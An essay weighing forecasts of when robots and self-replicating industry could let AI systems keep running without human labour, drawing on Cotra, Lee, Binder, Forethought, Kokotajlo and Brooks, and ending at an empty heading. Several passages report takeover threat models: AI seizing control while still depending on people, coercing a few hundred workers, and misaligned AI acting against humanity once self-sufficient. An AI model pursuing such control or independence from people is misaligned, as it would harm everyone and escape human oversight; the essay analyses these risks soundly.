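# Self-replicating robots and nanotechnology: what machines would need to do without human labour

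## What it would mean for machines to need no human labour

A self-replicating system is a set of machines that together can make a working copy of the whole set. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such systems in the late 1940s, and engineers later sketched factories that would copy themselves on the Moon. The subject now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems depend on human work. People mine the minerals for the chips that AI systems run on, manufacture the chips, build the power stations that power them and fix whatever breaks. If robots or other machines took over all of that work, AI systems could keep running without people.

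In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test of whether machines still need human labour. AI systems would pass if, after every human suddenly died, they could keep their power plants, mines, chip factories and robots working and go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely. Cotra calls a population of AI systems that would pass, together with its chips, factories and robots, "self-sufficient AI". She wanted a milestone that was directly linked to the risk she studies and more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that people argue over whether such a system already exists. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But they might seize control while still depending on people for physical work, so danger could well come before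 any AI passes the test.

To pass, the machines would have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out. They would also have to multiply, so a population that could hold its numbers steady for centuries but never expand would fail. For a while they could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but those savings run out. After that they would need to dig up high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up the buildings and power sources to run them. Cotra's definition goes further and requires growth over orders of magnitude, up to physical limits. Ores and energy sources would run out along the way, and the machines would have to discover new science to replace them.

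The test also depends on what people have installed. An AI system might be able to run power stations through robots, but if human crews still run them on the day everyone dies, the robots may not be in place in time. Cotra considers this a merit of the definition because she expects companies to automate their own production within a couple of years of being able to. She also expects an ambiguous period when robots are everywhere, a few people still do odd jobs, and nobody can tell whether those people are replaceable.

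### How many people, and what they would need to know

Milestones short of full self-sufficiency may matter more for policy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, discuss two ways to weaken the test. One is to ask how many people a given population of AI systems still needs. The other is to ask whether those people must be experts, such as experienced chip-factory engineers, or could be anyone who can work with their hands while an AI tells them what to do.

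Cotra imagines a thousand unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces and following AI instructions, while millions of robots do everything else. Lee agrees that an AI model could in principle run a whole society through people wearing earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

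The gap between a thousand and tens of millions comes mostly from where the leftover work is. Lee's examples are mines, logging, telephone poles and crawl spaces under buildings. A robot may do 99% of the job at a mine in Chile, but if a person must do the remaining 1%, that person has to be in Chile. So the share of working hours machines have taken over is a poor guide to the number of people still needed. If 100,000 sites each need one person on call for ten minutes a day, the total work is small, but they still need 100,000 people unless somebody redesigns the sites or a robot can travel between them. Cotra's picture requires such redesigns to have happened nearly everywhere.

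Cotra cares about how many people AI systems would need because coercion or a handful of willing defectors might be enough if the number were a few hundred, whereas a million would require something like the cooperation of a society. Her guess is that the number is now tens of millions, but nobody has yet mapped the whole chain of production to find out.

### Repairing, copying and supplying

People often confuse a machine's ability to repair itself with its ability to copy itself or to sustain the supply chain that both depend on. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who described a design for a self-replicating lunar factory, defined repair as anything a machine does to itself, including replacing worn-out parts, that leaves the number of machines, their designed mass and their complexity unchanged. They defined replication separately, as a machine's complete manufacture of a physical copy of itself.

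A machine can repair or copy itself without running the supply chain that makes its parts. A robot that replaces its own worn elbow motor has repaired itself, even though somebody else made the motor. A robot arm that assembles a second arm from a kit has in a sense copied itself, but the kit came from a factory. How impressive the copying is depends almost entirely on how much of the work is already done in the kit. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the limiting case, a robot that "reproduces" with one movement by pushing a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

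For machines to need no human labour, an industry as a whole has to be able to copy itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note on how fast physical production could grow after automation, says that individual robots probably won't be able to replicate themselves, but that many machines in a set of factories, each making parts for other machines, could do so collectively. No single person can make a car from ore either. A humanoid robot that could never build another humanoid robot might still be part of a self-replicating system, provided that other machines did what it couldn't.

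### Von Neumann's constructor

There is an old argument that no machine can copy itself. To build a duplicate, the machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann found a way out. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out his scheme, which has four components:

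- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description someone feeds into it;
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in turn;
- a description, written f(A + B + C), of how to build A, B and C.

The controller first switches on the copier, which makes a second copy of the description, f(A + B + C). It then switches on the constructor, which follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the new copy of the description to the new machine. The offspring, like its parent, is (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C).

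The regress never starts, because the description covers only A, B and C. It doesn't have to describe itself, since the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The machine must both follow the description and copy it. Without the copy, the offspring would be a complete machine with no instructions and couldn't reproduce, while copying alone would produce only more descriptions. Living cells work in much the same way. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, act as the constructor, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase acts as the copier. Other molecules control when each operates, and DNA is the description, which the cell both reads and copies.

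If the description also includes another machine, D, the constructor produces a D along with each copy of itself. A self-replicating factory can therefore make useful goods as well as copies of itself.

Von Neumann's proof is about logic. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he regarded bare self-replication as trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to know what it takes for machines to copy themselves without losing complexity. His informal physical version, the "kinematic" machine, sits in a sea of spare parts. It picks one up, checks whether the instructions call for it, and either joins it to the others or throws it back. The parts are free, plentiful and already finished, so any account of replication without human labour has to explain where they come from.

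### Closure

Closure is the share of its own needs that a self-replicating system supplies for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide the problem roughly as follows:

- Materials: can the system extract and process every substance it contains?
- Parts: if someone took the whole factory to pieces, could the factory make every piece?
- Energy: can it generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy?
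- Information: can it direct every step itself, with no outside designer, supervisor or remote operator?

Full closure means that a system can make every item it needs, in large enough quantities and fast enough. The system can still take in ore and sunlight from outside, but its machines must collect them without human help.

The usual evidence that full closure is possible is that industry already achieves it. Friedman, an engineer whom Freitas and Merkle quote, points out that the factories of the United States, taken together, can plainly make more factories, or there wouldn't be any. This is good evidence that materials, parts and energy can close at the scale of a large economy, but not that information can, because people direct those factories and also do much of the work by hand. Freitas and Merkle call such an economy self-replicating whoever controls it, but it fails Cotra's test.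 As evidence for full information closure, Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which copy themselves with nobody in charge, but do so on computers they didn't have to build. A chip industry also needs tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but never wrote down, and a system without people would have to hold that knowledge too or rediscover it. Freitas and Merkle also mention Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber and made finished cars from parts produced almost entirely on site. That is a remarkable degree of closure for a car, but to count as self-replicating, the plant would have had to make copies of itself.

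Closure is hard to design for because making a missing part often requires a new machine, which has parts of its own. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of parts stops growing only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. If that average is r, the additions form a geometric series, and the final list is 1/(1 − r) times as long as the first. At r = 0.5 the list doubles, and at r = 0.9 it grows tenfold. Nobody knew in 1982 how small a complete machine economy could be.

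Partial closure is easier, and several early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90–96% by mass was attainable. Those were paper estimates for factories that made particular products and did not copy themselves, so 96% is optimistic for a self-replicating factory, but it still shows the effect of a small gap. Suppose the seed, the first set of machines that people build and from which the system grows, weighs 100 tonnes, about what the NASA team proposed for its lunar factory. At 96% closure, each copy needs 4 tonnes from outside. After ten doublings there are 1,024 sets of machines, and the 1,023 new ones have needed 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tonnes of imports.

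The 4,092 tonnes of imported parts would help produce 102,300 tonnes of new machinery, a ratio of 25 to one and a bargain for anyone paying to launch cargo to the Moon. But the imports double along with the machinery, from 4 tonnes for the first doubling to 2,048 for the tenth, so the suppliers must expand as fast as the machines do. If the suppliers disappeared, growth would last only as long as the stockpile, and even a second stockpile of 4,092 tonnes would fall just short of the 4,096 needed for the eleventh doubling. After that, the imported parts would begin to wear out, and without replacements the population of machines would shrink.

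The missing 4% is also likely to include the parts that are hardest to make. Engineers call these "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that an animal needs but can't make. The standard examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These weigh little, so a percentage by mass overstates how close the system is to making all its own parts. Friedman notes that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips, and Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of machine to product at about 35,000 to one. A designer who wants to raise closure by mass therefore has good reason to leave chips until last, even though AI systems can't run without them.

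The last few percent of closure can also require far more raw material than the first 90%. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of finished machinery. For all three compositions they tried, 2 to 14 kilograms was enough to pass 90% closure. Reaching 100% took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 for one with the 84 elements that American industry used. These figures don't apply on Earth, where ores are far more concentrated than lunar soil, but designing machines to use fewer and more common materials would probably help here too. Estimates that assume a self-replicating industry must make every part in use today will overstate the difficulty.

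### Two kinds of machine, three views

One candidate for closing the remaining gaps is the general-purpose robot, which can do many different physical tasks without engineers redesigning it for each. Most factory robots can't do this, and a self-driving car handles a wide range of situations but only drives. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern as mental work, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, and then broad training brought coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. She sees no way other than general-purpose robots to cover the many odd jobs in mining, construction and repair. Many of these robots may at first have a human shape, because people built most existing equipment for human bodies. Lee thinks it will usually be cheaper to use specialised machines, with a person alongside to carry the parts over and fix the robot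 when it stops, an arrangement that would still require human labour.

The other candidate is atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects with every atom in a planned place. In the best-known proposals, tiny mechanical tools would position molecules so that they bond where the designer wants them, and larger tools would join the results into products. This approach appeals to people interested in self-replication because a very small machine might be simple enough to make all its own parts. Freitas and Merkle describe a molecular arm, designed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, that has about 4 million atoms in roughly 50 parts. Placing a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in about four seconds, whereas they estimate that a chip-making machine needs 24 days to produce its own mass in chips. But the arm exists only as a design, and the four-second figure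 assumes that the right molecules are supplied and every placement works. Bacteria already copy themselves in hours from common elements, so some people look to biology for a shorter route.

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that general-purpose robots could do all the necessary work within about ten years. Lee thinks this will take many decades and may never happen, because machines that work in a demonstration take so long to become cheap, durable and common. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that molecular or biological machines, designed by very capable AI systems, could arrive before robots have taken over the world's mines and factories. Forethought expects the opposite order, with people working under AI direction first, then robot factories, and nanotechnology last.

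## The view that robots could do all the work within about ten years

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. In her June discussion with Lee, she gave the same odds for ten years and added that it "very well could happen sooner". Most of her reasons are about robots, but her forecast covers every route, including tiny machines designed by superhuman AI, so her probability for robots alone is presumably a little lower.

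### Brains, bodies and profit

As Cotra understands it, companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand or the ten thousand, but the robots aren't very useful. She asks whether the problem is their bodies or their brains, and leans towards brains, which she thinks also held back self-driving cars. The answer matters a lot for the forecast because a company can copy better software onto every robot it has sold. If brains are the problem, a breakthrough would make the existing robots useful, and the main question would be how many more were needed. If bodies are the problem, engineers still have to design better hands and then work out how to mass-produce them.

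Cotra considers the question open and would like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, more production should bring the cost down. She would move her forecast for robots later if nobody knew how to build such a hand at any price, or if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

Her forecast also assumes that companies automate physical work and software work in parallel. In October 2025 she told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would probably outdo the best human experts at every computer-based task in the early 2030s. These systems could use human workers to build robots, and within a year or two they might control enough machinery to run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials. She said she was very unsure how hard the physical part would be, but that robotics was progressing for the same reasons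 as the rest of AI: large models, lots of data and imitation of people.

Cotra splits the path into finer steps in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI systems to be able to continue AI research by themselves, however badly, within a couple of years. A couple of years after that, losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people. Within another year, human involvement would only hinder it. The resulting systems could probably learn mining or electrical engineering from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would "mainly" be putting AI in enough places and building enough actuators, the motors, arms and other machines that do physical work. Her timeline for the research steps ends in about 2031, which leaves roughly five years for the mines, power stations and factories.

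Profit is another reason to expect automation soon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects within a year or two. Anyone who could build and run chip factories with fewer people would make a lot of money, so automation should arrive first where a shortage of labour most limits the supply of AI. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable, but he is less sure that they are limited by a shortage of routine labour, because the shortage may be of people with tacit knowledge.

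Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that a chip factory depends on thousands of components whose makers have less of a profit motive to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could read the textbooks for an obscure task, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error.

She expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to cause little delay, because the AI industry likes new technology, isn't heavily regulated, and could buy or replace slow suppliers. This is a fair description of AI companies and chip designers, but it fits mines and electricity grids less well.

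### From remote work to physical work

Cotra's forecast relies on AI systems learning physical work soon after they master mental work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most direct argument for this. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses "AGI" to mean an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. To do every remote job, he argues, an AI would need spatial reasoning, real-time control, the ability to predict how objects behave and the ability to keep learning. Mechanical engineers and animators use these skills at a desk. An AI that had them could also operate machines if it were given access to them.

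Whether Binder's conclusion holds depends largely on what counts as a remote job. If the term includes teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot at a distance, the conclusion is true almost by definition, and the hard question is when such an AI will exist. If it covers only desk work, the conclusion doesn't follow directly, because an AI could do desk work well and still lack physical skill, just as an engineer can calculate how tight a bolt should be and still be clumsy with a spanner.

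Binder's evidence that robot bodies are good enough comes largely from teleoperation. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Remote control let a person do the seeing and thinking, but it was worthwhile only where the person couldn't be physically present. If an AI could take the person's place cheaply, general-purpose machines would be worth building for far more kinds of work.

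Binder's other example is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, yet amputees farm and weld with it. He says that robot hands are already better than that, so a patient and intelligent controller should be able to do a lot with them.

Both examples are good evidence that skilled work doesn't always require a human hand, but weaker evidence that robots could do all of it. People used teleoperation for selected jobs where they had little choice but to accept that it was slow and expensive. Someone with a prosthetic hook still has a back, legs and often another hand, and can ask for help. Neither example shows whether a robot would last for years without a human mechanic.

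Binder also expects people to redesign the work. Coding agents don't type on keyboards, and a robot needn't hold a drill if the drill can be part of its arm. This should help most in new factories, and less in the old mines and crawl spaces that Lee worries about.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it worked around the clock. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. In a longer post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he revised in May 2026, Binder puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and says mass production could plausibly bring it below $100,000. Even at $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in about 20 weeks. His case probably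 depends much less on the robot's price than on whether it can work at a person's pace, day and night, with few breakdowns.

On this question, Binder assumes more than he shows. He writes that the remaining problems with dexterity and intelligence would be "straightforwardly solvable" given advanced AI, and he told a reader that his growth model assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already done. He also gives no date for AGI, which he says could come in 2030 or 2050. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems logically right to me, so Binder supports the order of events in Cotra's forecast but not her ten-year timescale.

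Binder answers the objection that a few tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. This is a reasonable argument about growth, provided that people can retrain and relocate, but it does not show that an economy could be self-sufficient. An economy that needs people for 5% of its tasks would stop without them, and after growing 20-fold it would employ as many people as before.

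### People directed by AI, then factories without people

In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical work to be automated after mental work. Mental tasks leave far more data, in documents and recordings, and avoid the difficulties of acting in the physical world. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it has trained one, whereas building millions of robots would take years even from a perfect design.

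In the meantime, AI systems would direct human workers through wearable cameras and microphones, much as in Cotra's example of a thousand unskilled workers. They could also look for improvements across whole factories and coordinate large projects. None of this requires better robots, so it could start early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it might raise physical output about tenfold, from three sources:

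- Better workers, about 2×. Within a firm, the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run organisations, about 3×. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- More manual workers, about 2×. People whose office jobs AI has taken over would move into physical work.

These gains multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10. They call the note rough and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain.

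The first two factors probably overlap, because top firms are likely to employ some of the best workers. Without the first, the total falls to six. Top firms may also have better machines, which an AI can't supply through an earpiece. The last factor is a guess, and twice as many workers would need more tools and more places to work. Steel output also depends on furnaces and electricity, so even perfectly coached workers would have to expand both before output could rise tenfold. A smaller gain could still speed up the construction of robots. But during this stage machines would depend on human labour as much as ever, and more people would be doing manual work.

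Autonomous factories come next, and Davidson and Hadshar expect them to arrive gradually. Robots would take over more and more tasks, leaving people the ones where their advantage was strongest, until robots were better than the best manual workers at everything. The first autonomous robots might specialise in making other robots, because that would be so valuable. Once robots and factories could make more of themselves, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots could then double in about a year, but they don't say when this stage would begin.

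### A robot economy soon after superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo expects a more abrupt change. He left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the world by 2030. In September 2025 he described the robot part of it to Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours. In the scenario, AI companies first automate their own research. That leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything and learns a new job from no more data than a person would need. At that point most people outside the companies are still working much as before. The superintelligent systems then need physical machines to make further progress, whatever their goals are.

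Cars and robots probably use similar components and materials, so the company that owns the superintelligence buys car factories, or works with their owners, and converts them. The converted factories produce factory robots, mining robots, construction robots, autonomous vehicles, machine tools and other machines, which people and robots use to build more factories. At first the company hires millions of people, many of them with no experience. The superintelligence watches them through their phones and tells them where each part goes. This is the same as Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, but it lasts only a short time before robots take over the work.

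Rodriguez says in her summary that the robot economy would take "months". When she asked Kokotajlo how much regulation, lobbying and slow adoption would hold it back, he said "enormously", and that this was why it took a whole year in the scenario. He based his estimate on wartime production. American factories that had made cars increased aircraft output by orders of magnitude during the Second World War, and Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, up from what he guesses was a few hundred. He then assumed that superintelligent managers could expand production about five times faster. He reasons that Elon Musk may build up industries twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so human performance hasn't reached a limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

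The wartime cases show that governments and companies can redirect factories very quickly when they have to. But people did the work in those factories, so the cases are better evidence of how fast humans could build robots than of how soon robots could manage without humans. The fivefold speed-up is about management and is based on a rough comparison between a few businessmen. Better management may not make concrete set or equipment wear in any faster. Kokotajlo replies to such objections that people also faced bottlenecks in wartime and overcame them, so the historical record already includes their effect. He says he has looked into several supposed mineral shortages and found none serious enough to change his conclusion.

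Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than Cotra's, though they have shifted. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that misaligned AI could act against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In September 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2029. The AI Futures Project reported in spring 2026 that his median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes these forecasts as conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible, which assumes that nobody chooses to slow down.

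| | What comes first | How quickly physical work follows | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI better than experts at all remote work | One year to a couple of years | More likely than not by 2036 |
| Binder | AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, with no superintelligence | Tens of millions of robots within a few years | None given |
| Forethought | AI that automates mental work and directs human workers | Gradually, as robots improve | None given |
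| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | About a year | As early as 2030 in the scenario |

### What has to be true

Only Cotra and Kokotajlo give dates for the change, and both forecasts depend on AI progress that hasn't happened yet. For robots to do all the necessary work by about 2036, the conditions below would have to be met. They aren't independent, since very capable AI would make most of them easier to meet.

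- AI that can do nearly all remote work, and learn new jobs from little data, arrives by the early 2030s.
- Better control is most of what robots lack, and engineers can fix any remaining problems with hands, touch and balance within a few years.
- Robots become durable enough, and easy enough for other robots to repair, that they don't need a large human maintenance crew.
- Together, the machines can make every part they need, including chips, and can acquire the tacit knowledge that experienced workers now hold.
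- Robots can do the last few per cent of the work at every essential mine, power station and factory, including jobs that offer little profit.
- Robot production grows fast enough. At one doubling a year, an industry making 10,000 robots annually would take ten years to reach 10 million. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, identify new factories and the supply of gearboxes as early limits.
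- Companies install the robots soon after they work, and governments don't stop them.

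## The view that it will take many decades, if it happens at all

Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI could plausibly arrive in 20 years at the earliest. In a June 2026 discussion with Cotra, he put the chance of it arriving by then at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it never arrives. This leaves a chance of more than 40% that it arrives between about 2046 and 2076, and 30–40% that it arrives later.

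According to Cotra, Lee had written on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he doubts that they would have enough capable bodies to control. He has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, and in his experience machines that work in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect.

### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

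Lee's favourite example is a wheeled robot that delivers lunch at four miles an hour. Its maker, Starship Technologies, put 25 of them on the campus of George Mason University in Virginia in January 2019. According to the university's *Robot Love* (2023), there were nearly 60 four years later. Lee visited, saw that the robots worked well, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later they aren't, and he can't say exactly why. He suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that the margins were thin. He doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough.

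The size of Starship's delivery robot fleet supports him. In Full Stack Economics' *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results*, from around 2022, Lee reported that Starship had 2,000 robots, up from 700 two years before. An executive told him that costs had fallen far enough for the company to expand as fast as it could. But the Swedish news report *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, from Realtid, puts the fleet at only 2,414 at the end of 2025. In June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) claimed more than 3,000 robots in eight countries, and announced that it was winding down its US campus business and moving 1,200 robots to other deliveries, mainly groceries. King (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that the company had been serving more than 60 campuses.

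Still, the example is weaker than Lee makes it sound. His April 2020 Ars Technica article, *The pandemic is bringing us closer to our robot takeout future*, said that human food delivery could seem anachronistic "in a decade or two", so the prediction has between four and fourteen years left. Starship also had to sign up restaurants, get permission from local authorities and compete with cheap couriers, and a mining robot would face few of those problems. The difficulty of maintenance is more relevant to mining robots. Starship's executive told Lee that keeping a robot running 18 hours a day was hard because the weak parts showed up only after it had driven up and down real hills.

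Driverless taxis are a harder technical problem. Lee says that ten years ago the software of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99%. That meant cutting mistakes by a factor of 100, and nobody could predict how long it would take. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects the company to need years more to build enough of them and win approval from regulators.

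Waymo has recently grown fast from a small base. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report of March 2026, says that paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000. That is about 26 million a year, or 0.2% of the 13.5 billion trips Uber completed in 2025. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wants to expand from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. But more cars don't automatically mean more useful work. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger.

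So Waymo's record supports only part of Lee's case. Its service took many years to become dependable, and nobody could forecast how long that would take, but rides then grew tenfold in less than two years. If general-purpose robots follow the same pattern, most of the delay will come before they work well, and the forecast depends on how close they are to working well.

### From a prototype to 100 million robots

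Lee thinks robots are a long way from replacing human workers. He thinks this would require humanoids, and no existing humanoid has a person's skill, stamina and durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. Once somebody has built a robot with all the characteristics of a human worker, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

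Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing is predictable once it gets going, because costs fall by a regular amount each time production doubles. But he doesn't think repair is as predictable. If a motor in the elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy one, however many the factory can make.

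The two forecasts are closer on manufacturing than they look. If production doubled every year, it would grow from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million in just over 13 years, which is within Lee's range. They disagree mainly about when to start counting. Cotra thinks the robot bodies now in production may already be nearly good enough, while Lee would start only when a robot can do what a person does.

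### Why people might stay

Lee also expects robots and people to remain complements, each making the other more useful instead of replacing it, because he thinks a specialised machine with a person alongside will usually be cheaper than a humanoid. He says such machines can already do 90% of most tasks, and he expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire people for the rest, and scale up.

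This arrangement could last a long time because each step of automation leaves less to gain from the next. When machines already do 95% of a job, a better robot can save only the last 5% of the labour, and those tasks are likely to be the most awkward.

Waymo's driverless cars still need people to handle things that a taxi driver would deal with. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who started building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands to factories, described these people in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Staff in a control room advise cars that are unsure what to do. Gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and other people tow, clean and charge the cars. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many cars asked for human confirmation at once that the staff couldn't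 keep up and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

But people do many of these jobs because their labour is cheap, and some would be easy to automate, for example by building car doors that close themselves. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars more information so that they could act more decisively, although Brooks saw this as removing a safety check. And if a growing machine economy ran short of people, wages for the remaining tasks would rise, and so would the reward for automating them. Complementarity is therefore a good reason to expect human labour to last a long time, but a weaker one to expect it to last forever.

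Lee treats the number of humanoids as the best sign of whether robots will replace human workers. If robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. If humanoids start replacing a growing share of workers, he could see that share reaching 100% "after a decade or so". He says cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with clumsy hands, if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

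### Planes and birds

Lee's case for "never" is that human bodies may have abilities that ordinary manufacturing can't reproduce. Nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch, even though planes are in some ways far more sophisticated than birds. Robots could have similar limits. Engineers can make a strong, precise arm, but steel and plastic wear out, and nobody knows how to make a finger that heals after a cut. A machine that matched a manual worker in every way might need a completely different technology, which could take decades to develop.

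Most walking robots walk differently from people. Brooks explains in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that people store energy in their tendons at each step and reuse it at the next. Most walking robots have stiff bodies instead, and when they start to tip over, powerful motors pump in energy to keep them upright.

The trouble with the analogy is that planes became useful without being able to land on branches as birds do. Self-sufficient AI would need machines that can do the necessary work, but they wouldn't need humanlike bodies. For example, a robot's finger doesn't have to heal if another robot can replace it, although machines would then have to make the spare part.

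Robots made of steel and plastic can also last longer than Lee's imagined prototype. Brooks reports that one of his company's Sawyer robots, which worked in an Oregon factory, shut down in late 2025 with 35,236 hours on its hours counter, equal to about 17 years of 40-hour weeks. But a Sawyer has no legs, and the counter doesn't record how often people repaired the robot.

Lee isn't sure about the analogy either. He told Cotra that he didn't want to argue strongly for "never", and that enough smart AI would probably "figure something out".

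### Brooks on how technology spreads

Brooks reaches a similar view from a longer history. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a 2026 essay, says that people make bad predictions because they confuse processes that run at very different speeds:

- Research: a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype: excitement can go from nothing to everywhere in about a year.
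- Deployment at scale: software typically takes 20 years or more, even though copies cost nothing to make, and hardware takes longer.
- Reshaping the economy: this takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment, as with electricity in homes or shipping containers.

Once an idea works in the laboratory, there is often a "gold rush" in which major improvements arrive every six months or so. Brooks thinks people see that pace and assume deployment will match it. But businesses have to reorganise around a new technology, and many wait to see how it works for others. Bell Labs, for example, began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and a free version, Linux, appeared in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.

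Self-driving cars took even longer. Brooks heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes a research contribution he made 40 years ago that took 30 years to start becoming practical and that drones and mobile robots now rely on.

Brooks's time scales suggest a very late date for self-sufficient AI, though he doesn't forecast one himself. He expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, mainly because they lack a good sense of touch. If deployment at scale then took another 20 years, skilled robot workers wouldn't be common until at least 2056. If it took 50 years, the economy wouldn't be transformed until after 2086. Lee's median, 2076, falls between these two dates.

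Brooks also gives some exceptions. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calculates a growth rate of 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology, and admits he didn't expect it. Even at that rate, robot production would take about 29 years to grow from 10,000 a year to 100 million. Germany deployed its V-2 rocket much faster, firing 3,172 at targets in the last eight months of the Second World War. That case supports Kokotajlo's argument that a government at war can move much faster than a market.

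A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. He replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all his other examples. His record is some reason to trust him, since by his own scoring his 2018 predictions were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But his reply warns of a common mistake without showing that the reader is making it. Binder points out that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

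### What robots may look like in fifteen years

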